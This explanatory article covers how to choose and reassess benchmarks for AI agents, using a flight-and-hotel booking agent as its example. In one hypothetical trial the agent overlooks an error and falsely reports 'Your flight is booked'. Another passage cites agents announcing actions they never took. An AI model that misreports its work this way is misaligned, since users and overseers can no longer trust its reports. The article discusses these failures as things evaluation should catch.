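# Choosing evaluation benchmarks for AI agents as their capabilities and environments change

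## What an agent benchmark is and why the choice must be repeated

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon replies with text, but an agent can search an airline's site, pick a fare, pay for it and return a reservation number. Developers use benchmarks to measure how well an agent does such work. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with an environment for the agent to act in and a fixed scoring method. More than a hundred exist, covering code repositories, websites, desktop computers, phones, scientific work and games, but a developer with a new agent has time to run perhaps a handful.

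The handful of benchmarks that suits an agent now may not suit it a few months later. The agent gains abilities, its developer gives it different work, and the benchmarks become less useful for distinguishing good agents from better ones. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the problem with a developer whose new agent books flights and hotels. The example is useful because the job is easy to describe and mistakes cost money.

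### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Zhu and colleagues count five differences between chatbots and agents. The first is the environment, which they think drives the rest. A chatbot acts only on the conversation, whereas an agent changes an environment such as a website, a code repository, an operating system or a simulated phone. Second, a chatbot takes instructions from a person, while an agent may also take them from its own review of earlier steps, from a fellow agent or from a supervising agent that has split up a larger job. Third, a chatbot gets feedback when the user objects, but an agent gets it constantly, through error messages, measurements, rewards and penalties. An agent booking travel might learn that a fare has sold out or that a card needs a second check. Fourth, agents perceive images, sound and other sensor data as well as text, so the same agent might have to read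 a seat map that exists only as a picture. Fifth, these differences lead to capabilities that a chatbot had little use for, chiefly planning, lasting memory and working through a task unsupervised.

Many chatbots now search the web and use other tools, so the line between chatbots and agents is less clear than the survey suggests. The five differences still work well as a list of what a test has to supply. A set of questions with reference answers can test a chatbot. Researchers first tested agents that operate phones in much the same way, by storing screenshots along with a human's taps and marking the agent against that recording. But there are usually several good ways to do a phone task, and a recording cannot respond when the agent chooses a different one. Later benchmarks therefore run an emulator, a program that behaves like a real phone and scrolls when the agent swipes.

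### One trial of a booking agent

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the basic terms. A task is a single test case with defined inputs and a stated criterion for success. A trial is one attempt at a task. The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial succeeded, and the trajectory is the full record of what the agent did during the trial. The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

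Suppose the task is to get a traveller from Boston to Lisbon on the evening of 12 May for under $700, with a hotel for three nights from arrival. The environment is a copy of a booking site with invented flights, invented hotels and a database of reservations. The testers reset it before each trial so that nothing remains from the last one. A trial might then run like this:

1. The harness gives the model the traveller's message, the booking rules and a list of tools for searching and booking.
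2. The model proposes a flight search. The harness runs the search and passes the results back.
3. Two flights fit. The model asks whether the traveller minds a stop, and a second language model, playing the traveller, answers that she would rather fly direct.
4. The model proposes booking the direct flight, which lands on 13 May. The site returns an error, because the fare has expired.
5. The model overlooks the error, books a hotel from 13 May and signs off with "Your flight is booked."
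6. The grader ignores that message and queries the database. It finds a hotel reservation and no flight, and the trial fails.

A developer who reads the trajectory will find the expired fare immediately, but a grader that checked only the closing message would have passed the agent. Anthropic likewise defines the outcome of a booking trial as whether the reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, applies this rule to tasks that change data. Its graders check that the site has recorded an order, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

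A tidy ending and a finished job can lie very far apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows. In a harness called Codex CLI, all 400 attempts ended normally and handed over something the grader could read, and the average score was 12 out of 100. In another harness, OpenCode, only 88% of attempts ended normally, but the average score was 70. In a third, Pi CLI, the average was again 12, and in two attempts out of five the model's reasoning at some point announced an action that never followed. (Those missing actions do not explain the low average by themselves, since the other attempts in that harness scored almost as badly.)

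Checking the final state has its own weakness, because someone has to specify what that state should be. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did.

A single trial also proves little, because the same model acts differently on the same task from run to run. Zhang and colleagues gave every agent four tries at each task. The model MiniMax M3, in OpenCode, solved 82% of 45 software repairs at least once, but only 63% of its individual tries succeeded.

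### A score belongs to the model and the harness together

Leaderboards tend to print a percentage next to the name of a model, which invites the reader to credit the model with all of it. But the harness decides how much of the history the model sees, turns its proposals into actions, and determines when to retry and when to stop. The researchers behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran several models in two different harnesses on the same 50 airline tasks, such as changing a flight. Their results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, includes these success rates for models of 2025:

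| Model | Benchmark's tool-calling harness | General-purpose harness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 56% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 54% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 48% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |

A travel company that looked only at the middle column would pick o4-mini, which also cost about a sixth as much to run there as Claude Opus 4.1. With only the right-hand column, it would pick Claude Opus 4.1, which leads there by a wide margin. Each figure comes from a single run, and each task counts for two percentage points, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. But the fall from 56% to 18%, or from 28 solved tasks to 9, is hard to attribute to chance.

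Scores on the software repairs also depend on the harness. MiniMax M3 scores 63% in OpenCode, almost twice as high as DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, but in Codex CLI it drops to 31% and falls behind DeepSeek. On VitaBench, however, where agents use service tools over many turns of conversation, Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 stayed between 45% and 51% in all four harnesses they tested.

Papers disagree about how large this effect generally is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, they note, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved to a different one. Their claim is probably too strong as a general rule.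 *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found that changing the harness never changed a model's pass rate by more than 8 points, and most of the differences could have been chance. However, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

A developer cannot tell in advance which of these cases applies, so the safe course is to run the benchmark with the harness customers will get and treat a published score from any other harness as a rough hint.

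### What the test is for

The developer has to say what decision the result will be used to make before anyone can judge whether a benchmark suits the travel agent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to settle their purpose first because every later decision depends on it, from the choice of benchmark to how they report results. The draft that NIST, the US standards institute, introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also puts objectives before benchmarks, and says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

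One common purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer choose which model to put inside an agent. The developer keeps the tasks, the grader and usually the harness fixed while swapping the model. The tasks must be hard enough that some candidates fail and easy enough that some succeed. Published results on the same benchmark help the developer check their own. According to Anthropic, teams that already have tests can move to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking.

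A developer who wants to find an agent's weaknesses needs tasks that the agent mostly fails, with trajectories that somebody has time to read. An overall percentage is nearly useless for this because it doesn't show, for example, that the agent mishandles overnight flights.

When deciding whether to release an agent, the developer needs tasks that resemble customers' real requests, under ordinary conditions, and a pass rate close to 100% on anything the agent must not get wrong. A set of tasks that every candidate passes may be just right for this decision, even though it is useless for comparing models. For that reason Descript, whose agent edits video, keeps one suite to measure quality and another to check that what used to work still does.

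The purposes also require different ways of running the test. To measure the most a model can do, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows testers to adjust the prompt over successive runs until the model performs at its best. The resulting score is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with the one prompt it ships with.

### Why a good choice goes stale

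A benchmark can become less useful through saturation or contamination. It is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best agents. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, came close to saturation when leading scores rose from 40% to over 80% within a year. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data, which can raise the score without any gain in ability. Answers can also leak through the harness. In December 2025, the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew all results from one harness after finding test-set examples in its demonstration file. Benchmark makers respond with new versions. The airline tasks now also appear in Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026), a collection of 375 tasks in four areas of customer service, so a developer comparing scores has to check which version each one came from.

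Even a sound benchmark can become unsuitable when the agent changes. In its first version, the travel agent takes one complete request from a user it doesn't know, searches, calls the booking tools and finishes. Zhu and colleagues suggest one web-browsing benchmark and one tool-calling benchmark for that agent, as the first stage of a two-stage selection method. Four later changes to the agent can make those benchmarks unsuitable.

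The most obvious reason to repeat the choice is that the agent gains new abilities. A developer may teach it to ask questions, rebook after a cancellation or plan a trip with five stops. If the old tasks require none of these, the score stays flat even as the agent improves or breaks in those areas. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its tests posed coding problems to be solved in one shot, while the model's gains were in longer, more complex work. Qodo saw the improvement once it built tests of that kind.

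The environment can change while the agent stays the same. A frozen copy of a booking site makes trials repeatable, but companies redesign the checkout pages on their live sites, and fares can change between the search and the purchase. Passing a test on a year-old copy is therefore weak evidence that the agent can use the current site.

The agent takes on safety duties once it holds the traveller's payment card and passport number. It must finish the booking without paying for anything she did not approve or passing her details to a site that does not need them. A grader that checks only for the reservation will pass an agent that broke both rules. Zhu and colleagues listed mistaken payments among the harms that the benchmarks of 2025 still did not cover well.

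Last, the agent begins serving regular customers with histories instead of strangers. One always takes an aisle seat, and another refuses to fly before nine. If both type the same request, they should get different bookings. A benchmark that allows only one correct final state per request will mark one of them wrong.

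## Matching an agent's environment and capabilities to benchmark categories

Zhu and colleagues offer the developer of the travel agent a two-stage method for narrowing the long list of benchmarks to a few. In the present-focused stage, the developer identifies the benchmark categories that fit the agent as it is now and compares the benchmarks within them. In the future-oriented stage, the developer considers how the agent is likely to change and picks further benchmarks to watch.

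Zhu and colleagues think richer environments drive agents to develop new abilities, so they classify benchmarks both by the environment each one supplies and by the capability it tests. Every agent has a place in both classifications.

### Environments, capabilities and attributes

The six environments are coding, web, operating system, mobile, scientific and game. Few customers need an agent to play games like Sudoku, but researchers use games to test general abilities such as planning and reasoning.

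The capabilities are planning, self-reflection, interaction, memory and general ability. Planning means breaking a job into steps the agent can carry out. Self-reflection means using feedback to find and correct mistakes, and memory means storing information and using it later. Benchmarks of general ability test several of these capabilities at once.

Agents interact at three levels. At the lowest level, the agent calls tools with a fixed set of functions, and benchmarks test whether it understands the request, finds the right tool and calls it correctly. At the middle level, it deals with people, who leave things out and change their minds, so it may have to ask questions. At the highest level, it cooperates or competes with other agents.

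The table gives one or two examples for each category. The Terminal-Bench example comes from Anthropic, and the rest come from the June 2025 survey by Zhu and colleagues. The examples show what kind of test each category contains, but a developer choosing today should look for newer versions and competing benchmarks.

| Category | Benchmark | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in real GitHub repositories |
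| Coding | Terminal-Bench | Finish technical jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source |
| Web | WebArena | Carry out tasks on self-hosted sites that closely resemble real ones |
| Web | WorkArena | Do office work on a live copy of ServiceNow, a workplace platform |
| Operating system | OSWorld | Complete 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with mouse and keyboard |
| Mobile | AndroidWorld | Follow instructions on an emulated phone, with details that vary between runs |
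| Mobile | AndroidArena | Work across several apps under limits such as not pressing the payment button |
| Scientific | ScienceAgentBench | Write and run code for data-driven research |
| Game | BALROG | Explore, manage resources and plan ahead in games such as Crafter |
| Planning | Natural Plan | Plan trips, meetings and calendars from information already in the prompt |
| Planning | REALM-Bench | Keep simulated supply chains and disaster responses going through disruptions |
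| Self-reflection | LLF-Bench | Improve at a task after receiving feedback in words |
| Interaction with tools | BFCL | Choose and call functions, singly or several in parallel |
| Interaction with people | τ-bench | Serve a simulated airline or shop customer while obeying company policy |
| Interaction with agents | MultiAgentBench | Cooperate and compete in shared programming work and games |
| Memory | LongMemEval | Combine and update facts from many sessions, and abstain when it cannot answer |
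| General ability | GAIA | Answer assistant-style questions that need browsing, tools and attached files |

After choosing the categories, a developer still has dozens of benchmarks to consider. The survey lists 26 in its web table and 17 in its tool-calling tables. The developer narrows these down by comparing their attributes, mainly modality, task domain, data source and metric.

If the travel agent has to read seat maps, modality matters, because a text-only benchmark cannot test that. For web benchmarks, the tables also record how realistic the pages are. MiniWoB uses synthetic pages on which an agent clicks buttons and fills in toy calendars, so it isn't needed for evaluating a booking agent. Metrics can rule out other benchmarks. Mind2Web scores whether the agent picks the right element on a recorded page, while WorkArena scores whether it completes the task, which is closer to what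 a traveller cares about. For tool-calling benchmarks, the tables record whether the functions are real and whether the agent has to chain its calls. A booking agent has to chain them because the flight's arrival date determines the first night at the hotel.

Zhu and colleagues provide no attribute tables for self-reflection or general ability, so developers interested in those categories must rely on the prose descriptions.

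### A first shortlist for the travel agent

Zhu and colleagues classify the travel agent's environment as web and its main capability as interaction, specifically tool calling. They pick WebVoyager and ComplexFuncBench from these two categories.

WebVoyager tests the agent on live websites, where it sees both text and images. Tasks depend on connections between pages that are far apart, so the agent must keep track of what it found earlier. People and a language model share the grading.

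ComplexFuncBench is text-only and uses functions related to Booking.com, the travel site. The agent has to find a sequence of calls that satisfies several constraints at once, and some of the values it must supply are only implied by the request. The score combines precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were right, recall is the share of the required calls that it made, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

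F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a trip requires four calls, and the agent makes five, of which three are right. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 67%. If the missing call was the one that reserves the flight, the traveller has no flight. Scores like these help a developer find which calls go wrong, but they are a poor estimate of how many customers get their trip.

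The attributes justify choosing ComplexFuncBench much better than they justify choosing WebVoyager. ComplexFuncBench is the only tool-calling benchmark in the tables whose domain is booking, which is nearly enough to justify choosing it. At least seven of the 26 web benchmarks use live sites, including AssistantBench, which has long multi-step tasks, and Online-Mind2Web. The example gives no reason to prefer WebVoyager to either. The table's metric for WebVoyager doesn't help, because it is the agreement between human graders and the model GPT-4V, which measures the quality of the grading rather than the agent.

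The two benchmarks have large gaps. The survey's descriptions of them don't mention payment, cancellation or asking the traveller questions. Payment is hard to test on live sites because a completed booking would cost real money. The questions are missing because the developer in the example selected only interaction with tools on the form, while the survey classifies asking for clarification as interaction with people.

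Selecting both would have added τ-bench and its simulated airline customers. ComplexFuncBench is probably still worth keeping for a while, even though most benchmarks of conversation with people largely test tool calling, as Zhu and colleagues observe. A conversation on τ-bench can fail because of a misunderstanding or a badly formed call, and a narrower test helps to separate the two.

A more basic question is whether the agent in the example clicks through web pages or calls booking functions directly. WebVoyager tests page navigation, which an agent that searches and books only through functions will never do, and ComplexFuncBench tests function calls, which a browser-only agent will never make. The pair makes sense for an agent that does both. For any other agent, one of the two benchmarks is on the shortlist because people loosely describe both approaches as working on the web.

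### Choosing benchmarks to watch

For the future-oriented stage, Zhu and colleagues describe ten trends in agent evaluation. Environments are moving from text towards images and video, from fixed data towards changing data, and from checks of the final state towards checks along the way. Agents increasingly work in teams and hold longer conversations. Other agents are taking over grading from people, and tests are starting to account for individual users. Metrics are becoming more detailed and expanding beyond success to cover efficiency and social effects. The developer can use these trends to find ways to improve the agent and to predict how others will judge it.

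For the travel agent, the method yields three benchmarks to watch:

- BFCL, in case the environment changes. Its maintainers keep it current by releasing new versions.
- ST-WebAgentBench, as safety and robustness become part of the score. It measures whether a web agent completes its tasks without breaking policies.
- PEToolBench, as the product becomes commercial and starts using customers' histories. It tests whether an agent chooses tools that suit a particular user.

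BFCL is a strange choice for the first of these purposes. New releases keep its tasks fresh, but they don't necessarily make anything change while the agent is working, as happens when a fare expires. WebVoyager, already on the shortlist, is a closer match, and Zhu and colleagues themselves give it as an example of a benchmark that changes along with the internet.

The example also leaves out two trends that affect a travel agent early on. Longer conversations matter as soon as the agent is allowed to ask questions such as whether the traveller minds a stop, and checks during the session matter when it handles several tasks at once. The survey illustrates these checks with a user who wants a flight booked in 20 minutes while the agent also organises a document and searches for information. A test that checks only the final result could miss that the agent booked the flight an hour late.

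Zhu and colleagues also do not say when a developer should move from watching a benchmark, which takes little effort, to running it. The developer can reasonably wait to run a personalisation benchmark, because a new agent has no customer histories to use. But the agent can misuse a payment card on its first day, so the developer should move a safety benchmark into the present-focused stage as soon as the agent can spend money.

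### Three other classifications

Anthropic sorts agents into coding, research, computer-use and conversational types. Computer-use agents work through the screen, with clicks and keystrokes instead of function calls, so the developer of the travel agent has to decide how it will access flights before choosing a benchmark. An agent that talks to travellers and calls functions is conversational. Anthropic's examples of benchmarks for that type are τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which both include airline tasks. If the agent also works in a browser, it is a computer-use agent too, and WebArena is also relevant.

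Anthropic gives grading advice for each type. For conversational agents, it recommends checking the final state, limiting the number of turns where that matters, and having a model judge the tone against a written rubric. Research agents need graders that check whether sources support the claims and whether the answer covers the key facts. This advice is useful to a developer who will eventually write tests, but four types are too few to help someone choose between similar benchmarks.

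*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) covers 283 benchmarks for language models and sorts those for agents into four categories. Specific capability benchmarks test one skill in isolation, such as planning or tool use. Integrated capability benchmarks test how well an agent combines several skills. Domain proficiency benchmarks cover professional work in fields such as finance, medicine or law, and safety and risk benchmarks cover misuse, attacks and hazards.

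These are dimensions of an evaluation, so one agent can need all four. For the travel agent, the specific tests might include WebWalkerQA, in which an agent searches through layers of web pages for information. Ni and colleagues place τ-bench under integrated capability, next to TravelPlanner, in which an agent gathers information and plans trips within constraints in a large simulated environment. None of the domain benchmarks is about travel. For safety, AgentHarm tests whether an agent goes along with malicious requests, including fraud.

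The three shortlists have no benchmark in common, as the table shows. The column for Zhu and colleagues holds only their present-focused choices.

| What the agent must do | Zhu and colleagues | Anthropic | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find its way through web pages | WebVoyager | WebArena | WebWalkerQA |
| Call booking or search tools | ComplexFuncBench | τ²-bench | τ-bench, TravelPlanner |
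| Talk with the traveller | None | τ²-bench | τ-bench |
| Plan a whole trip | None | None | TravelPlanner |
| Turn down a harmful request | None | None | AgentHarm |

Part of the difference comes down to judgement, since another developer could pick other benchmarks from the same categories. The empty cells are more informative. A developer who follows the example of Zhu and colleagues never tests a conversation, and one who follows Anthropic's four types isn't prompted to think about misuse. The list from Ni and colleagues is the fullest, mainly because their scheme treats safety as a separate dimension. But they file TP-RAG, a benchmark with 2,348 travel-planning tasks, under "Others", where a developer reading only the part on agents would miss it.

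*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) begins with what makes a system an agent. Its Agent Compendium, a public online collection of metrics and benchmarks, has five components. Environmental interaction is how the agent perceives and changes its surroundings. Learning and adaptation covers using resources well and adjusting to new conditions. Autonomy is the ability to work without human guidance, goal-directed behaviour is the pursuit of objectives, and temporal coherence is keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time.

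The Compendium is more useful for deciding what to measure than for producing a shortlist of benchmarks. One example is fault robustness, the ability to cope when tools fail. The developer runs a set of tasks normally, runs it again with timeouts and error messages added, and divides the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. If the travel agent completes 80% of its bookings normally and 60% with faults, its fault robustness is 0.75. The developer can do this with any benchmark that allows changes to the tools, without finding a new one. The developer also needs to report the normal success rate beside the ratio, because an agent that completes only 20% of its bookings under both conditions scores 1.

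Considering autonomy also means asking how often the traveller should have to step in, which the other classifications leave out. Lassiter and Bent include a human intervention rate and several scales of autonomy. On the scale they take from the OECD, an agent that proposes a booking and waits for approval has low autonomy, however good it is at finding flights. A benchmark in which the agent acts alone from start to finish would test this agent in a role it does not have.

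The Compendium's coverage is weakest for temporal coherence. Its metrics for this property compare numerical representations of the system's internal state, which developers usually cannot see if they rent a model from another company. Lassiter and Bent recommend that researchers develop benchmarks for state awareness and memory. In the meantime, developers can use the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues list in their memory category, including LongMemEval.

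### How far to trust the method

Sorting benchmarks by environment and capability works well for ruling out unsuitable ones, such as a Linux kernel benchmark for a booking agent. It is much less useful for choosing among the rest, partly because the categories are coarse and overlap. For example, the survey lists OmniACT under both web and operating system environments, and ML-Bench under both coding and scientific environments.

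A benchmark's category can also depend on how people run it. In the original version of SWE-bench, testers put relevant code into the prompt, and the model wrote a repair without exploring the repository. Zhu and colleagues say that models used in this way behave "more like semi-agents". Later harnesses gave the model a terminal to search and edit files, so the same repair tasks tested a full agent. Developers can't tell from the benchmark's name alone which setup produced a published score.

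The survey is not always accurate. At one point it lists τ-bench as a game benchmark, although its own table correctly describes airline and retail conversations. It also says that WebArena relies on human judges, whereas Anthropic describes automatic checks. The sources also disagree about τ-bench. Anthropic says it covers several aspects of success, in a passage that mentions tone, while Zhu and colleagues record no explicit evaluation of the interaction beyond task accuracy. A developer who cares about tone should read the grader's code before relying on either account.

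The tables are also out of date. The survey's coding table does not include Terminal-Bench, and its table of conversations with people has τ-bench but not τ²-bench. Lassiter and Bent plan to avoid this problem with an AI-assisted tool that flags relevant new papers for researchers to review. That would automate part of keeping a catalogue up to date, though the developer would still have to choose benchmarks from it.

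Using the classification also requires the developer to know which capabilities matter. For the travel agent, it is easy to guess that tool calling matters but harder to guess how much memory contributes. CapaBench, one of the general benchmarks in the survey, could help estimate these contributions. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that calculates the average contribution of each part of an agent across combinations of the other parts. If a better planning module adds little in any combination, the developer can postpone a planning benchmark. This result holds only for the tasks on which the developer measured it, so the developer has to choose some tasks first.

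The most serious weakness is that the method itself is untested. Zhu and colleagues work through one imaginary developer's choice, but they do not show that WebVoyager and ComplexFuncBench would predict the travel agent's success with customers better than two popular benchmarks chosen without the method. A fair trial would take several agents already in use, have some developers choose benchmarks with the method and others without it, and compare how well each set of scores predicted completed bookings, complaints and refunds. The other three classifications have not been tested this way either, so their neatness is no reason to prefer one of them.

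For now, the method is most useful as a checklist. The developer should mark every category that applies, not only the main one. For the travel agent, this means marking interaction with people as well as interaction with tools. It also helps to write down the steps of a real booking, from the first question to the refund, and look for each step in the shortlisted benchmarks' tasks. An afternoon of reading tasks would have revealed that cancellations were missing, which the survey's tables don't show.

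## Measuring how closely a benchmark resembles the agent's real work

A developer can find out what a benchmark is missing by reading its tasks. To judge how much the gap matters, the developer has to sort those tasks and the agent's real work into the same categories and compare them. Researchers have compared benchmarks this way with work across the whole US labour market and with the logs of a single agent. The two comparisons can lead to different choices of benchmark, and the one using logs is more useful to someone building an AI travel agent.

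### Mapping tasks onto occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. To be included, a benchmark had to place the agent in an interactive environment and contain at least some tasks that people do at work.

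The researchers built two classifications from the database. The one for domains starts with 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and branches into occupations and their tasks. The one for skills starts with four broad groups, such as interacting with others, and branches into 9 and then 41 activities. A path is a route from the top of a classification down to its most detailed level. The mapping then works like this:

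1. The researchers draw tasks from a large benchmark in batches of five and stop when new batches raise coverage by less than a threshold of 0.1. This left 10,288 tasks from the 43 benchmarks.
2. A language model, GPT-5, receives each task's instructions and a list of the paths, and picks every path that applies.
3. The researchers count the distinct paths and calculate coverage:

coverage = distinct paths that the tasks map to / all paths in the classification

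The sampling rule saves a lot of money on repetitive benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the sampled tasks and replayed the rule 500 times, it stopped after an average of eight TravelPlanner tasks, because those tasks are so alike. But the shuffles used only tasks already in the sample, so they cannot reveal a rare kind of task among the 16,533 WorkArena tasks that the researchers left out.

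People also checked the model's labels. According to the paper's main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. According to the appendix, three annotators checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% on domains and 93% on skills. Either way, roughly one label in ten is open to dispute. Many of the disputes come from vague tasks, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

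### What the 43 benchmarks cover

Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. Skill coverage is higher because even a task in a narrow occupation can involve several general activities, such as getting information and analysing data.

The domain figure appears to count job families rather than occupations or their tasks, because every domain percentage in the results is a multiple of 1/23. If so, 56.5% means that the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 families, and a single task is enough for a family to count as covered. The public part of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, covers five families with only nine tasks.

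Coverage looks much less even when we count tasks instead of families. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management has only 1.4% of the mapped examples and legal work has 0.3%. One label in ten is open to dispute, so the exact figure for legal work is unreliable, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain the overall concentration in computing.

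Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight jobs by how much each skill matters. (The paper puts the pair at under 5%, but the two figures add up to 5.5%.) Benchmarks give very little attention to interacting with others, although most jobs require it. An AI travel agent has to ask questions and handle complaints, so its developer will probably have to look harder for tests of conversation than for tests of search.

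Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of this pattern, because benchmark makers favour work that is easy to specify and check. They also acknowledge that programming may deserve extra weight because software can do work in many other fields. That reason is relevant to a company building a general coding agent, but matters little to the developer of a travel-booking agent, who needs to know whether the agent can rebook a cancelled flight.

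### Why high coverage is not the same as fit

A developer who ranked benchmarks by domain coverage would choose badly. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks mapped | Domain coverage | Skill coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| GAIA | 300 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| WebVoyager | 300 | 30.4% | 34.1% |
| SWE-bench | 300 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| TravelPlanner | 300 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

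GDPval touches 11 job families and TravelPlanner touches two. But TravelPlanner is much nearer to a travel agent's work, and its low coverage is a consequence of specialising in it. (Its skill coverage may not be comparable with the others. 44.4% is four-ninths and not a multiple of 1/41, which suggests that the researchers counted the nine middle-level skill categories for this benchmark.)

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with five tasks per occupation, 220 in all, released publicly. The agent receives a request, often with reference files, and produces something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The benchmark excludes tasks that involve communication between people, personally identifiable information or proprietary software. These exclusions cover much of an AI travel agent's job, because it has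 to talk to the traveller, enter her passport number and use the company's booking tools.

Adding occupations would not solve this. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including purchasing managers and environmental scientists. The combined set covers 80 occupations, which is useful for studying the economy, but the developer still would not know whether the agent can book a hotel.

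Occupations are also too broad a unit for comparing a benchmark with a particular job. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that compiling a table of figures can be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, with different standards for each. They propose recording four things about a benchmark: the activity it represents, the setting, the work product it requires, and the part of that product that the score checks. Filling in the same record for the travel agent gives a quick comparison:

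| | Travel agent's job | GDPval | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Finding, booking and changing trips | Professional work in 44 occupations | Planning trips within constraints |
| Setting | A conversation, changing fares and booking tools | One request with the full context | A query and tools for collecting information |
| Product | A correct reservation | A file such as a spreadsheet | A travel plan |
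| What the score checks | Whether the reservation matches what the traveller approved | How experts rank the file against a professional's | Whether the plan satisfies the constraints |

TravelPlanner is easily the closest match on activity, but the last two rows show its limits. *TravelPlanner* (2024) contains 1,225 queries, and an agent can satisfy all of a query's constraints without reserving anything. TravelBench, introduced in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), comes closer in setting. It uses queries, preferences and tools collected from real use, and tests whether an agent can draw out preferences over several turns and recognise a request it cannot fulfil. It still focuses on planning, so the developer needs another test for payments and cancellations.

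### Comparing a benchmark with the agent's own log

Once an agent has users, its log is a better reference for its real work than the labour market. The developer labels a sample of logged requests and the benchmark's tasks by type, then compares each type's share of the two sets. The following figures are invented for illustration.

| Type of request | Share of the agent's log | Share of the benchmark | Smaller share |
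|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Booking | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Changes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Adding up the smaller shares gives an overlap of 70%, on a scale from 0% for mixes with nothing in common to 100% for identical mixes. The score looks respectable even though the benchmark contains no change requests and a fifth of the agent's users want a change.

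Another benchmark with 20% search, 30% booking and 50% changes would also have an overlap of 70%. Other things being equal, the developer should prefer it, because reweighting can easily correct an uneven mix but can't make up for a missing category. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of searches and 80% of bookings, which gives it a score of 88% on the benchmark in the table. To estimate success on the agent's real mix, the developer multiplies each category's success rate by its share of the log. Search and booking contribute 45 and 24 points, a total of 69. Changes could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the estimate lies between 69% and 89%. To narrow that range, the developer has to find or write some tasks about changes.

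*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands, using 76,155 logged sessions from employees of one organisation as the reference. The paper reports total variation distance, and subtracting that from 1 gives an overlap with the log of about 20% for SWE-bench, 3% for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 0% for WebArena and OSWorld. The last two scored zero because none of their tasks fell into the paper's categories for OpenClaw, which does not mean that browser and desktop tasks are unrealistic. Finer categories also generally lower the overlap, so a developer should fix the categories before looking at any benchmark and use the same ones throughout.

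Lv and colleagues also built a benchmark from the log, but even this benchmark overlapped with its source by only 73%. To turn a session into a task, they had to reconstruct the files, rewrite the request to stand alone and write a program to check the result. The 76,155 sessions yielded 281 tasks. Sessions that depended on private services or credentials were more likely to be lost, and a travel company would face the same problem with payments. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real scientific requests, keeps the mix of requests intact by leaving out both the reconstruction and the checking program, but its scores then depend entirely on judges.

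A log can also miss tasks that customers want done. If the travel agent has always refused to change bookings, customers will have stopped asking, so the log will contain few requests for changes even if many travellers want them. Before launch, there is no log. In both cases, records from the company's human booking staff are probably a better guide to what travellers want.

Frequency also doesn't measure harm. If 1% of requests concern a duplicate payment, a benchmark that omits them can still overlap with the log by 99%. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each test scenario by its consequences as well as its frequency. With extra weight on dangerous cases, the score no longer estimates average success, so a developer should report the weighted score and the average success rate separately.

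### Matching the length of the work

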